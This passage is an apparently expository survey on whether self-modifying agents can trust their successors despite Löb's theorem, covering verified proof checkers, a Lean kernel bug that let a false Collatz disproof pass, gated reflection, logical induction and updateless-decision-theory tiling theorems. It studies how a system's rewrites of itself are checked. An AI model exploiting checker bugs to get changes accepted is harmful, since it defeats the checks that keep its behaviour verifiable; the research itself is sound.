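A proof checker is a much simpler program than an agent because it only accepts or rejects proofs. Logicians and programmers have verified several proof checkers with proof assistants, which are programs that help people write formal proofs and check them. Verifying a proof checker this way is close to A1's task of approving A0 from its source code.

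Verifying a proof checker has two parts. The first is to show that the checker accepts a sentence only if its theory proves that sentence (line 1 of the five-line argument). The second is to show that what the theory proves is true (line 3). *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) criticizes people for confusing the two and wrongly concluding that no one can verify a proof checker in its own logic. Gödel's theorem limits only the second part, which the paper would leave to logicians. It adds that most consistency proofs "more or less assume the desired conclusion".

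Milawa, a theorem prover by Jared Davis, even replaces its own checker. It starts with a small, slow checker for a logic of recursive functions. It may install a new checker once it has a proof that

if the new checker accepts φ, then □φ,

where □ refers to the original rules. Davis used this to install a series of increasingly powerful checkers. The condition ends in □φ rather than φ, so Löb's theorem does not stand in the way. Milawa then treats φ as a theorem, much as an agent under Weaver's simpler remedy acts on □(b → G).

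Milawa approves each checker only when it has a proof about that checker. To prove in advance that every checker it might install will be reliable, Milawa would need to assume that the conclusions of all future installation proofs are true, which again requires instances of the soundness schema. In 2014 Magnus Myreen and Davis proved the general guarantee outside Milawa, using the proof assistant HOL4. They showed that Milawa prints only true statements, and they extended the proof to the machine code that runs it. Their theorem relies on HOL4's stronger logic and on a formal model of the processor.

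### Universes as an extra assumption

Like HOL4, the proof assistant HOL Light uses higher-order logic (HOL), in which statements can be about functions and sets as well as individual objects. John Harrison produced two versions of a proof that HOL Light's kernel, the small core that checks every proof, is sound and consistent. In plain HOL Light, he verified a version of the kernel that lacks the axiom of infinity. To verify the full kernel, he had to add an axiom stating that a very large collection of sets, called a universe, exists.

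*HOL in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) located the boundary more exactly by formalizing a version of HOL inside the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Without the axiom of infinity, the inner logic has a model with one individual object and only finite collections of functions. Isabelle/HOL can construct this model and so prove the inner logic consistent. The inner logic is too weak to contain arithmetic, so Gödel's theorem does not apply to it.

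The axiom of infinity states that some function on the individuals never gives two of them the same value but misses at least one individual, as "add one" misses 0 on the numbers 0, 1, 2, …. No finite model can satisfy it. Isabelle/HOL can still prove that the inner logic is consistent with the whole list "there are at least 1, 2, 3, … individuals", since a finite model satisfies any finite part of the list. But Isabelle/HOL cannot extend this result to the axiom of infinity, which is strictly stronger than the list. Benzmüller and Kirchner needed to assume a universe only for the proof that the inner logic is consistent with the axiom. Their model is modest by the standards of set theory, since each of its domains can be built from the natural numbers by forming the set of all subsets finitely many times.

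If A1 uses full HOL, it can prove the soundness of an A0 that uses HOL without infinity, but that A0 cannot do ordinary arithmetic. To prove the soundness of an A0 that uses full HOL, A1 must assume a universe that A0 does not have. In both cases A0's logic is weaker than A1's, just as T₆ is weaker than T₇.

Ramana Kumar, Rob Arthan, Myreen and Scott Owens, and later the Candle project, extended the soundness result to HOL's rules for adding definitions. They treat the universe's existence as a condition of the theorem rather than as an axiom. Roughly, they proved that if a large enough universe exists, everything the kernel accepts is true.

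In 2015 Fallenstein and Kumar turned this into a step that a self-replacing system could use. Their program produces HOL4 proofs of sentences of the form "if HOL proves φ, then φ", again assuming that a large enough universe exists.

1. Inside the universe, HOL4 constructs a model of HOL.
2. By the soundness theorem, anything that HOL proves is true in that model.
3. HOL4 proves that φ means the same inside the model as outside it. So if φ is true in the model, φ holds.

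The third step is necessary because A1's goal concerns its own registers, not a copy of them in a model. The result is consistent with Löb's theorem because HOL4 proves the conclusion only under an assumption that HOL does not prove.

This works for a successor that doesn't need the assumption itself. If the successor also assumes a universe, the parent must assume a larger one that contains it, and each earlier generation must assume a larger one still. Fallenstein and Kumar's *model polymorphism* addresses this by leaving the number of universes unspecified, as parametric polymorphism does with κ. Parent and successor can then use the same general statement instead of counting down from a fixed number. This requires an infinite hierarchy of universes, which HOL cannot prove to exist. Set theorists regard such assumptions as fairly mild, but the system still accepts them without proof.

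### Rocq and Lean

The MetaRocq project (formerly MetaCoq) uses the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) to verify a checker for Rocq itself. In Rocq, checking a proof amounts to checking that a program has the right type. The project's results include a correct and complete type checker for Rocq's core language (Sozeau, *Touring the MetaCoq Project*, 2021).

According to *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023), the MetaRocq checker assumes *normalization*, which means that simplifying any well-typed program eventually ends. This assumption takes the place of a proof in Rocq of its own soundness. Rocq's rules exclude any fully simplified proof of a contradiction, so if every proof can be fully simplified, Rocq is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, Rocq therefore cannot prove normalization for its whole theory. MetaRocq also took for granted the part of the checker that ensures recursive definitions terminate.

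Rocq sorts its types into numbered levels, also called universes. *Towards a Scalable Proof Engine* (2023), which concerns a tool that simplifies formulas inside Rocq, reports as folklore that Rocq with at most four additional levels can prove normalization for Rocq with n levels. Löb's theorem rules out a function that turns every coded Rocq expression into the expression itself, so the paper's remedy is to leave the arrangement of levels open and fill it in for each use. Fallenstein and Kumar's variable number of universes serves a similar purpose.

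The proofs for Lean cover less. Lean4Lean is a checker for Lean, written in Lean, that can check the whole of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) proves some basic properties of Lean's rules but has to leave others as conjectures, including that an expression can have only one type, up to equivalence. Carneiro had published a proof of this earlier but then found an error in it. The checker also can't rely on normalization, which fails for Lean, so it stops after 1,000 nested calls.

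Carneiro (2026) proved parts of the kernel correct in the published version of *Lean4Lean* and reported that the work had uncovered a soundness bug. These results concern whether the program follows Lean's rules. Carneiro had an older argument on paper that the rules are consistent, which uses ordinary set theory with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals (sets so large that set theory cannot prove they exist). That argument did not cover everything in the current version of Lean. As of January 2026, nobody had formalized the proof that Lean's rules are sound in their intended set-theoretic model, according to POPL's *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026).

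An error in the program can matter as much as one in the theory. In July 2026, Kumar published a "disproof", written with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* recounts that Lean accepted the disproof because of a bug in how its kernel handled "nested inductive types". Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report. Carneiro's paper argument did not cover nested inductive types, among other features.

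The first line of A1's argument was false here because the checker accepted something that was not a proof. An agent that acted on whatever Lean accepted could have taken any action, even if Lean's theory was sound. Lean's release notes distinguish bugs that only a malicious program running alongside the kernel can exploit from bugs that also affect separate proof checking.

### Proofs attached to each change

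Computer scientist Nada Amin wants to use proof checkers to control programs that modify themselves while they run. Some programming languages let a program inspect and change the interpreter that executes it, which is called reflection. Reflection makes programs very hard to reason about, since any line might change what the others mean. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026) that reflection is worth reconsidering because proof checkers have become practical and language models can now write proofs for the changes they propose.

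Amin's scheme has a program that can change, a gate that admits or refuses each change, and a proposer that nobody has to trust. In the main example, the program that can change is a tower of interpreters. The user's program is at level 0, level 1 runs it, level 2 runs level 1, and so on. A memory cell at level 1 holds the rule for applying a function to its arguments, and the user's program may replace that rule if the gate admits the change.

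The gate requires a Lean proof that the new rule is a *conservative extension* of the old one, meaning that it adds behavior without changing what was already defined. For example, (2 3 4) is normally undefined because 2 is not a function. The gate accepts a rule that treats a number in this position as an instruction to multiply, because (2 3 4) then gives 24 and (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a rule that doubles every numerical result, because that would change (+ 1 2) from 3 to 6, so no valid proof can exist.

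These proofs avoid the Löbian obstacle because, as in Milawa, each is a finished proof about one particular change. The guarantee holds across successive changes because a conservative extension of a conservative extension still preserves the original behavior. This resembles the untrusted suggester, in that a fixed checker still decides which changes are accepted.

The guarantee is weak evidence that a change is good. A rule under which (2 3 4) gives 17 would also preserve every result that was already defined. If the original interpreter made a mistake in arithmetic, the gate would block the correction. A1 needs to know that A0's actions achieve G, which is a much stronger property than preserving existing behavior.

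The program may change the gate's policy, but only through the gate one level up. The trusted kernel that checks the proofs stays outside the system, so the program can change the criteria for accepting a change but not the rules of proof. If the program replaces the policy with a weaker one, the proofs that the new policy accepts no longer guarantee that the original behavior is preserved. The gate above would have to require that the new policy still guarantee this. As long as the new policy demands the same kind of proof, this requirement raises the question from the 2013 model again, because the gate above must ensure that future changes also preserve the behavior. Amin lists the proof theory of such repeated reflection among the open questions.

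## Agents that hold beliefs with probabilities

A1 cannot prove line 3 of the five-line argument, "if T proves that an action achieves G, then it does", but its designer has good grounds for believing it. An agent could also believe line 3 on good grounds if its action rule accepted strong evidence as well as theorems. It would then need probabilities for mathematical sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities.

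### Knowing one's own probabilities, almost

Let P(φ) be the probability that a system assigns to the sentence φ. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász looked for a system whose language contains a symbol for P. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) described their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, because a language that cannot define its own truth can still contain its own "subjective probability" function.

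They require P to be *coherent*, which means that one can give weights to the models of T so that P(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true. Theorems then have probability 1 and contradictions have probability 0. P must also obey a reflection principle. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

P outside the quotation marks is the system's actual probability function, and P inside them is the symbol the system uses to talk about that function. If P(φ) is 0.3, the system is certain that its probability for φ lies between 0.29 and 0.31, and also between 0.299 and 0.301, but it does not have to be certain that the probability is exactly 0.3.

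The principle does not give an agent exact knowledge of its own probabilities, and a self-referential sentence shows why. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence Q that is true exactly when the agent assigns Q a probability below 30%, so Q ↔ P("Q") < 0.3.

1. Suppose P(Q) is below 0.3. The system is then certain that it is below 0.3, which is what Q states, so P(Q) = 1. This is a contradiction.
2. Suppose P(Q) is above 0.3. The system is then certain that Q is false, so P(Q) = 0. This is also a contradiction.
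3. So P(Q) is exactly 0.3.

If the system knew this exact value, it would know that Q is false, and P(Q) would be 0. But it knows only that the value lies in every interval around 0.3. It assigns a probability of 30% to the value being very slightly below 0.3, and 70% to it being 0.3 or very slightly above.

"Very slightly" has to mean by more than zero but by less than 1/10, 1/100, 1/1000 and so on. No ordinary fraction is that small, but nonstandard models contain such quantities. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent P that obeys the principle puts all its weight on nonstandard models. According to the post, this is because the weights must add up correctly over infinitely many cases. If they only have to add up over finitely many, standard models are enough, and many of the desired properties still hold.

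### What the existence proof gives

*Walkthrough of Definability of Truth* sketches the proof that such a P exists. For each coherent P that is certain of T's axioms, the proof considers all the true statements of the form "P(φ) lies between a and b". It then assigns to P the set of coherent probability functions that are certain of all these statements. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that some P belongs to its own set, which means that this P is certain of every true statement of this form about itself.

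The proof gives no way to find this P, and no program could compute it. A program that could calculate P(φ) to within 0.1 for any φ could also sort sentences into two groups, with everything T proves in one and everything T refutes in the other. Logicians have shown that no program can do this for a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic.

The system also cannot believe the general principle it obeys. The *Walkthrough* notes that a contradiction follows if P is certain of it. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that any positive probability, however small, also leads to a contradiction. Let R be the statement "P is coherent and obeys the reflection principle", and suppose P(R) > 0. The argument uses Q′, a variant of Q that states "given R, my probability is below 30%".

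1. If R is true, the reasoning about Q applies to Q′ and shows that the probability of Q′ given R is exactly 0.3. Q′ is therefore false.
2. The system can follow this reasoning, so it gives "Q′ and R" a probability of 0. The probability of Q′ given R is therefore 0.
3. By the reflection principle, the system is certain that this probability is below 0.1.
4. By line 1, the probability is 0.3 if R is true. So the system is certain that R is false, which contradicts the supposition.

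The post's author had hoped to start with a system that gave R some small probability and strengthen it by repeatedly conditioning on R. The result rules this out, although a weaker principle might still work. For A1, the result means the system can be right about each of its probabilities separately but cannot endorse a statement that begins "for every φ". A1 needs such a statement for its argument because it does not know what A0 will do.

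Fallenstein's technical report *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*, mentioned in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), found that the logic also fails the button test. An agent can be certain that someone will eventually press the button even though nobody ever does. This is possible because, in nonstandard models, a press can happen at a "time" later than every ordinary number.

### Löb's theorem with thresholds

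Later in 2013, Stuart Armstrong checked whether Löb's theorem still holds if "T proves φ" becomes "φ has a probability of at least 90%", or some other threshold below 100%. Two of the derivability conditions carry over easily. Necessitation is replaced by the system giving theorems a probability arbitrarily close to 1. In the replacement for distribution, the uncertainties add, so if "if φ then ψ" has a probability of at least 99% and φ has at least 98%, then ψ has at least 97%.

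Internal necessitation changes more. If φ has a probability of at least 90%, the system can be nearly certain that this probability is at least 89.9%, or any other figure below 90%, but it cannot always be nearly certain that the probability is at least 90%.

To see the effect on Löb's proof, let L be the sentence "if L has a probability of at least 90%, then φ". Assume the system proves "if φ has a probability of at least 80%, then φ".

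1. Suppose L has a probability of at least 90.1%.
2. The system is then nearly certain that L has a probability of at least 90%. This is the weakened condition.
3. Combining this with L itself gives φ a probability of about 90% or more.
4. Therefore φ, by the assumption.

In the original proof, the conditional established at this point was what L stated, so T could prove L. Here the system has proved only "if L has a probability of at least 90.1%, then φ", whereas the threshold in L is 90%. A finer calculation can lower 90.1% to 90.001%, but never to 90%.

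A different proof might have avoided the gap, so Armstrong also gave a counterexample. The system disproves 3 × 5 = 12. If it can also prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that 3 × 5 = 12 has a probability below 90%. The conditional "if 3 × 5 = 12 has a probability of at least 90%, then 3 × 5 = 12" is then a theorem, because the system can disprove its first half. If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the system would also have to prove 3 × 5 = 12, which it doesn't.

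Armstrong concluded that identical systems of this kind could trust each other to within an arbitrarily small margin, provided that someone found a P that was both well defined and computable. The counterexample to Löb's theorem removes an argument against trust, but it does not show that A1 can trust A0. As with Rosser's predicate, it covers a claim that the system has already settled, while A1 needs to rely on A0 about claims that A1 has not settled.

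A1 should not want the conditional for every φ, because if A0 is well calibrated, one in ten of the claims it considers 90% likely will be false. A1 would do better with the statement that claims A0 considers 90% likely are true about 90% of the time. A0 also has to be able to learn, but the P of 2013 already gives every theorem a probability of 1, so an agent using it would have nothing left to learn by calculation.

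### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory has the same limitation. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if nobody has calculated the digit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that starts out ignorant of such facts and improves as it computes.

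*Logical Induction* treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in φ pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing otherwise. On day n, anyone can buy or sell shares at that day's price, written Pₙ(φ). Meanwhile, a slow program lists theorems. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy that a program can produce in polynomial time makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

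For example, if a program always outputs numbers in a certain range, a trader who notices the pattern can keep buying shares in "the next output will be in this range" while they are cheap. This forces the price up, often long before the reasoner could run the program. If nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" must settle near 10 cents.

The paper gives an algorithm, unlike the 2013 existence proof. Each day, the algorithm considers more traders, limits how much each can lose, and searches for prices at which their combined trades earn almost nothing. It can even price the self-referential sentence "today's price for me is below 30 cents", whose price tends toward 30 cents as the days pass. The traders' strategies have to vary smoothly with prices, so none can profit from the difference between slightly below and exactly 30 cents.

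A logical inductor that learns from PA's theorems never becomes certain that PA is consistent, even in the limit, because PA does not prove its own consistency. However, for any computable function f, the probability it assigns to "no PA proof of up to f(n) characters ends in a contradiction" approaches 1 as n grows, even if f grows too quickly for anyone to check those proofs. Parents with a limit on proof length had to write out a proof of such a statement for each limit.

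### The self-trust theorem

Informally, the self-trust theorem states that if a logical inductor supposes that it will later give φ a probability above p, it already gives φ a probability of at least about p. For the exact version, choose a sentence φₙ, a threshold pₙ and a later day f(n) for each day n, all by efficient programs. Let Hₙ be 1 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) is above pₙ, and 0 otherwise. Let Eₙ be the inductor's expectation on day n, and let [φₙ] be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Then

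Eₙ([φₙ] × Hₙ) ≥ pₙ × Eₙ(Hₙ) − (an error that tends to 0 as n grows).

The theorem uses a continuous version of Hₙ, which rises from 0 to 1 as the later price moves from pₙ to slightly above it.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose the threshold is 90 cents. Contract D pays one dollar if the later price of φ is above 90 cents, and contract C pays one dollar if that happens and φ is also true. If D costs 40 cents today, the theorem requires C to cost at least about 36 cents. If C costs only 30 cents, a trader can buy one C and sell nine-tenths of a D, which brings in 6 cents. If the later price turns out to be 90 cents or less, both contracts are worthless and the trader keeps the 6 cents. If the later price is higher, the trader sells a share of φ for more than 90 cents, which is enough to pay the 90 cents owed on D. If φ is then true, the dollar from C pays what the trader owes on the share.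 A trader who could repeat this forever would make unlimited profits, so the underpricing must disappear over time.

This is the kind of trust that A1 lacked, at least for beliefs. The inductor relies on its later probabilities without knowing what they will be, as the Vingean principle requires, and its later self does not have to be weaker. Löb's theorem does not interfere, because the inductor never has to accept "if I will believe φ, then φ" as a theorem.

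The theorem shows that the error tends to 0 but does not bound how quickly, so it guarantees nothing about any particular day. It covers only sentences, thresholds and dates that an efficient program can choose. It also concerns one inductor at two times, so a parent that wants to build a successor with a different algorithm needs another argument. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and point out that it does not make decisions.

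### From beliefs to successors

An agent that trusts its later beliefs may still distrust its later choices. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* lists two posts from 2018 in which a researcher writing as Diffractor tried to extend the theorem from one to the other. (How an agent should choose actions from its probabilities is a separate problem.)

In the first post, an agent picks whichever of two actions has the higher expected utility each day, according to a logical inductor. The agent eventually expects to do at least as well by making its own choices as by following any other efficient program for a fixed number of days, a result Diffractor credits to a colleague. The agent therefore has no reason to hand over control for that period.

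The proof works only if the agent can calculate in advance what the other program would do. The program cannot respond to its surroundings or to the inductor's later prices, although most successors worth building would do both. The result therefore relies on the foresight that the Vingean principle was meant to exclude.

The fixed number of days causes another problem. The agent trusts itself for two days by reasoning about its trust one day ahead, and so on, and each step adds a small error. The errors shrink over time, but the number of steps may grow faster than they shrink. Diffractor compares this to swimming to a distant island that keeps receding, where a swimmer may believe that anyone who kept swimming would arrive, but stay on shore for fear of giving up along the way.

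The agent also has little evidence about choices it never makes. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* constructs an inductor in which one rich trader places misleading bets about what would happen if the agent took a certain action. The agent doesn't take it, so the bets are called off and the trader never loses money. This problem is especially serious for rewriting one's own code, since an agent that has never done so has no record of the results.

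*Probabilistic Tiling Preliminary Attempt*, the second post, considers only one step ahead and shows that an agent that maximizes expected utility would keep choosing successors that do the same. This result depends on four assumptions.

- The value the agent expects from "whatever I do" equals the value it expects from the action it actually takes.
- The environment responds to what the agent does and does not punish it for how it decides.
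- The later agent can work out what any rival program would do next, and can copy that action without adopting the program.
- The agent trusts its later expectations even after supposing that some sentence φ is true.

Diffractor calls the last assumption "emphatically false in general". Let φ be "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7". If the agent supposes φ, it gives φ a probability of 100%. But even if φ is true, the agent will probably still give it about 10% tomorrow, because it won't have calculated the digit by then. Supposing φ is different from expecting to learn φ, and the self-trust theorem doesn't cover supposing it.

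The assumption is more plausible if the later agent is sure to know whether φ is true. In the proof, φ is a sentence about which action the agent takes now, and the later agent will have seen that action. A commenter objected that a logical inductor never becomes certain of a true but undecidable sentence. Diffractor replied that the proof needs only sentences settled by the next step, but later became less confident about the assumption.

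Even then, the proof uses exact equalities, while a logical inductor satisfies the corresponding equalities only approximately and in the limit. Looking one step ahead might keep the errors from building up, but Diffractor did not prove this. A later attempt, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, uses an inductor to weaken the assumption of logical omniscience in the 2025 theorem by Demski and colleagues, but the resulting gap disappears only in the long-run average.

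### Conclusions that can be withdrawn

Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu took another approach in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), which studies *heuristic estimators*, hypothetical algorithms that estimate mathematical quantities from informal arguments. In such an argument, one assumes that two things are unrelated until someone points out a connection. For instance, about one in ln n of the numbers near n is prime, so one might first estimate the chance that n and n + 2 are both prime as 1/(ln n)². The estimate then changes with the further argument that n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even.

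The 2022 paper suggests that a heuristic estimator may be able to trust itself because its conclusions can be withdrawn. Löb's derivation requires each line to remain established while later lines build on it. A heuristic argument for "my arguments are reliable" doesn't permanently establish the conclusions that rely on it, since a specific objection to a particular conclusion can override it. This is a reason to think the obstacle might not apply, but it doesn't prove that a self-trusting estimator exists. The approach also shares a drawback with Jeroslow's revisable theories, which is that A0 may enter 3 and 5 before anyone raises the objection.

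Christiano, Neyman, Xu and two others tried to make the idea precise in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024). Their principle is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it expected its estimate to be 5 too low, it should already have added 5. A stronger version requires the estimator's current estimate to equal its best guess of what it would conclude from additional arguments. A logical inductor achieves something similar in the limit, but here the property would have to hold at every stage. The paper argues that an ideal estimator should have this property but does not construct one, and it identifies obstacles even to the weaker goal of errors that average to zero.

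## Agents that maximize expected utility

An agent that trusts its later beliefs still has to decide how good an action must be before taking it. In the 2013 design, any action that achieved the goal sentence G was good enough. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff chose this satisficing rule because it kept the model simple.

An agent can have a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, in place of the goal G. The closest counterpart of the 2013 rule then accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a threshold. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff pointed out that an agent using this rule can be very wasteful. Suppose its threshold is 2 × 10¹⁵ and it has a plan worth 10¹⁶. A lottery that carries out the plan with probability 1/5, and otherwise achieves nothing, has an expected utility of exactly 2 × 10¹⁵. The agent may therefore choose the lottery and lose four-fifths of the plan's expected utility.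 A higher threshold helps only if the designer knows how much the agent can achieve, because an agent with a threshold above 10¹⁶ would reject even the full plan.

### What the coin showed

In a second example from the 2013 paper, an agent has a threshold of $20 for accepting an action. One action pays either $50 or $10, depending on a coin the agent cannot see. The agent assigns a 3/8 chance to the larger payment, so it values the action at $25, which is above the threshold. But one component of the agent has seen the coin and suggests the action only when it pays $10. The agent accepts each time and always receives $10, half its threshold. Its estimate of $25 was correct for the action in general, but far too high for the cases in which this component suggests it.

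If T proves that an action achieves G, it still proves this after any axiom is added, even "an untrustworthy component suggested the action". An expected value, by contrast, can rise or fall as information comes in. Here the action's value falls from $25 to $10 if the coin landed badly and rises to $50 if it landed well. A1 can therefore reuse A0's proof unchanged, but it cannot treat its own estimate of an action's value as settled when A0 will choose that action using facts A1 lacks.

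The agent can correct its mistake by estimating what the action is worth given that the component suggests it, which requires knowing how the component decides what to suggest. Knowing this can also raise the component's value to the agent. Suppose the alternative is a guaranteed $20, and the component always picks the larger payment. It takes the $50 when that is available and the $20 otherwise, for an average of 3/8 × $50 + 5/8 × $20 = $31.25. Fixing either choice in advance would earn less on average. To recognize this advantage, the agent has to put a value on "whatever the component chooses".

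Whenever a maximizing parent considers a successor, it must show that leaving the choice to A0 is worth at least as much as every alternative, including a version of A0 forced to take a particular action. The 2013 parent could ignore these alternatives as long as A0's own actions were good enough.

### Updateless decision theory

The tiling theorems that Demski, Hsia and Rapoport published in March 2025 concern agents that follow *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation, judged by its initial probabilities, or *prior*. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only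 if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, the expected value of being an agent that pays is 1/2 × (−$10) + 1/2 × $100 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that updates on this fact refuses. Before the toss, such an agent would have wanted to rewrite itself into one that pays, so its design does not tile, whereas a UDT agent pays without rewriting itself.

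Despite its name, an updateless agent can use new information. In the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, the post's author explains that it may well decide to make a later action depend on what it learns if its prior favors doing so.

Dai proposed two versions of UDT. UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, for the observation the agent has just made. UDT 1.1 chooses a *policy*, which assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button, then loses its memory of the choice, learns that this is the second round and chooses again. It receives $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 compares the policies and presses green both times. UDT 1.0 predicts its choice in the other round. If it assigns probability q to pressing green in that round, pressing green now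 has an expected value of 10q dollars and pressing red 5(1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is below 1/3.

### Choosing everything at once

Demski and colleagues count an agent as tiling if it never strictly prefers to rewrite its later decisions. The later agent will exist anyway, so the earlier one only has to lack a reason to change it, whereas the parent in the 2013 paper needed a positive reason to build its successor.

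In their model, for every action that modifies the agent, there is another that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. For example, a robot that can rewire its circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to solder. For UDT 1.1 they make one assumption, Policy Fairness, which states that two policies have the same expected utility if they lead to the same outward behavior. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because agents of any design would have a reason to change their code if the environment gave lower utility to agents that left it alone.

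The proof takes any policy that includes rewrites and constructs another that makes no rewrites but takes the same actions the rewrites would have led to. Both policies produce the same behavior, so they are equally good, and the agent has no reason to prefer the one with rewrites.

This result does not meet the Vingean principle, as Demski and colleagues acknowledge. UDT 1.1 chooses every later action in a single calculation, so the later agent does no reasoning that the earlier one would need to trust. The calculation is also enormous. An agent with ten yes/no sensors and two possible actions has 1,024 possible observations, so it must compare 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, or about 10³⁰⁸.

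### Choosing one action at a time

UDT 1.0 leaves later decisions open, so an agent that follows it must trust itself. It can also fall into the trap with the buttons, which would give it good reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues first exclude such traps with a blanket assumption. The assumption is that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also judges each of that policy's actions, considered individually, to be at least as good as its own. Tiling then follows quickly, but they criticize their own theorem for resting on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

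Their third theorem replaces this assumption with five more specific ones. To illustrate with the registers, suppose the agent enters both numbers itself, first 2 or 3 in the first register and later 5 or 6 in the second, without seeing or remembering the first number. The pair 2 and 6 has the right sum and product and is worth 10, while the pair 3 and 5 has only the right sum and is worth 4.

| | Second number 5 | Second number 6 |
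|---|---|---|
| **First number 2** | 0 | 10 |
| **First number 3** | 4 | 0 |

At the first register the agent also has a self-modifying option, m, which is to enter 2 and rewrite its program so that it will enter 6 at the second register. The theorem shows that the agent does not strictly prefer m, given these assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification.* A rewrite fixes the agent's action in exactly one other situation, and the action it fixes is not itself a rewrite.
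- *Fine-Grained Fairness.* A rewrite is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewrite and then taking the fixed action anyway. So m is worth as much as entering 2 and later entering 6 by choice.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax.* "Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value. Suppose the agent will enter "the second number of the best pair", whatever that turns out to be. With a suitable first number, it must expect to do at least as well as the best pair does.
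- *Action Coordination.* The agent is certain that the second number of the best pair is also the number that looks best when it considers the second register alone.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure.* The agent is certain that it will enter whatever number its decision rule selects, although it may not know which number that is.

Let V(a) be the expected utility of entering a first, and V(a, b) the expected utility of entering a first and b second. Let J be the description "the second number of the best pair", and S the description "the second number that looks best by itself". Below, a ranges over ordinary entries without any rewriting.

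1. V(m) = V(2, 6). Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. V(2, 6) ≤ the highest V(a, b). No pair is worth more than the best pair.
3. The highest V(a, b) ≤ the highest V(a, J). Faith in Joint Argmax.
4. The highest V(a, J) = the highest V(a, S). Action Coordination.
5. The highest V(a, S) = the highest V(a). By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already knows that it will enter S, so supposing this changes nothing.

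Together, the lines show that V(m) is no higher than the value of the best ordinary entry. In the example, both are 10. The number 6 appears only in the first two lines. From line 3 on, the agent refers to its later choice only by description, which is why Demski and colleagues regard the theorem as Vingean. Limited Self-Modification ensures that line 1 involves only one fixed action and no further rewrites.

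Without Action Coordination, the agent can fall into the button trap. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that it will enter 3 first, whatever it enters second. If it evaluates the second entry alone, 5 has an expected value of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and 6 has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 = 2. The agent would therefore enter 5 second, and an option to rewrite this choice would be worth taking.

The theorem shows only that the agent does not *strictly* prefer a rewrite. The agent is indifferent between m and simply entering 2, so it might still rewrite itself if it breaks ties at random.

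### Knowing how good the next move will be

Demski and colleagues are most uneasy about Faith in Joint Argmax, one of their five assumptions. They compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what it is, and they call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

In the register example, the violation is complete. Suppose the agent has not yet worked out its second number, and thinks that if it enters 2 first, it will then enter 6 with probability 80% and 5 with probability 20%. Then V(2) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so the agent prefers the rewrite, which is worth 10. If the agent's probabilities obey the laws of probability, V(2) is always a weighted average of V(2, 5) and V(2, 6), which reaches 10 only if all the weight is on 6. To satisfy all five assumptions, the agent must be certain that it will enter 6. It can remain unsure only between actions that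 it considers equally good.

The assumption is also very close to the conclusion. By lines 4 and 5, the highest V(a, J) equals the highest V(a), so Faith in Joint Argmax requires that an ordinary first entry, with the second number left open, be worth at least as much as the best pair. If the agent has a rewrite available for every pair, this is exactly what the theorem concludes. The proof is still informative because it translates a preference about rewriting into a belief about the agent's own decision rule, but it does not explain how an agent could come to hold that belief.

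Certainty about the later action causes a further difficulty. V(2, 5) is the utility the agent expects if it enters 5, and the standard definition leaves this undefined when entering 5 has probability 0. In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski notes this problem for evidential decision theory, which values actions by the same kind of supposition as UDT 1.0. Demski mentions that several remedies are possible but does not choose one.

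J also describes the agent's own expected values, so the agent needs probabilities about its own probabilities. Demski and colleagues suggest using the probabilistic reflection principle of 2013, but no program can compute a P that obeys it. They would rather build on logical induction, which raises a different problem. An agent that follows UDT judges every action by its prior, and a logical inductor's earliest probabilities can be almost anything because it has not yet had time to calculate. The agent would be bound by commitments based on those early probabilities.

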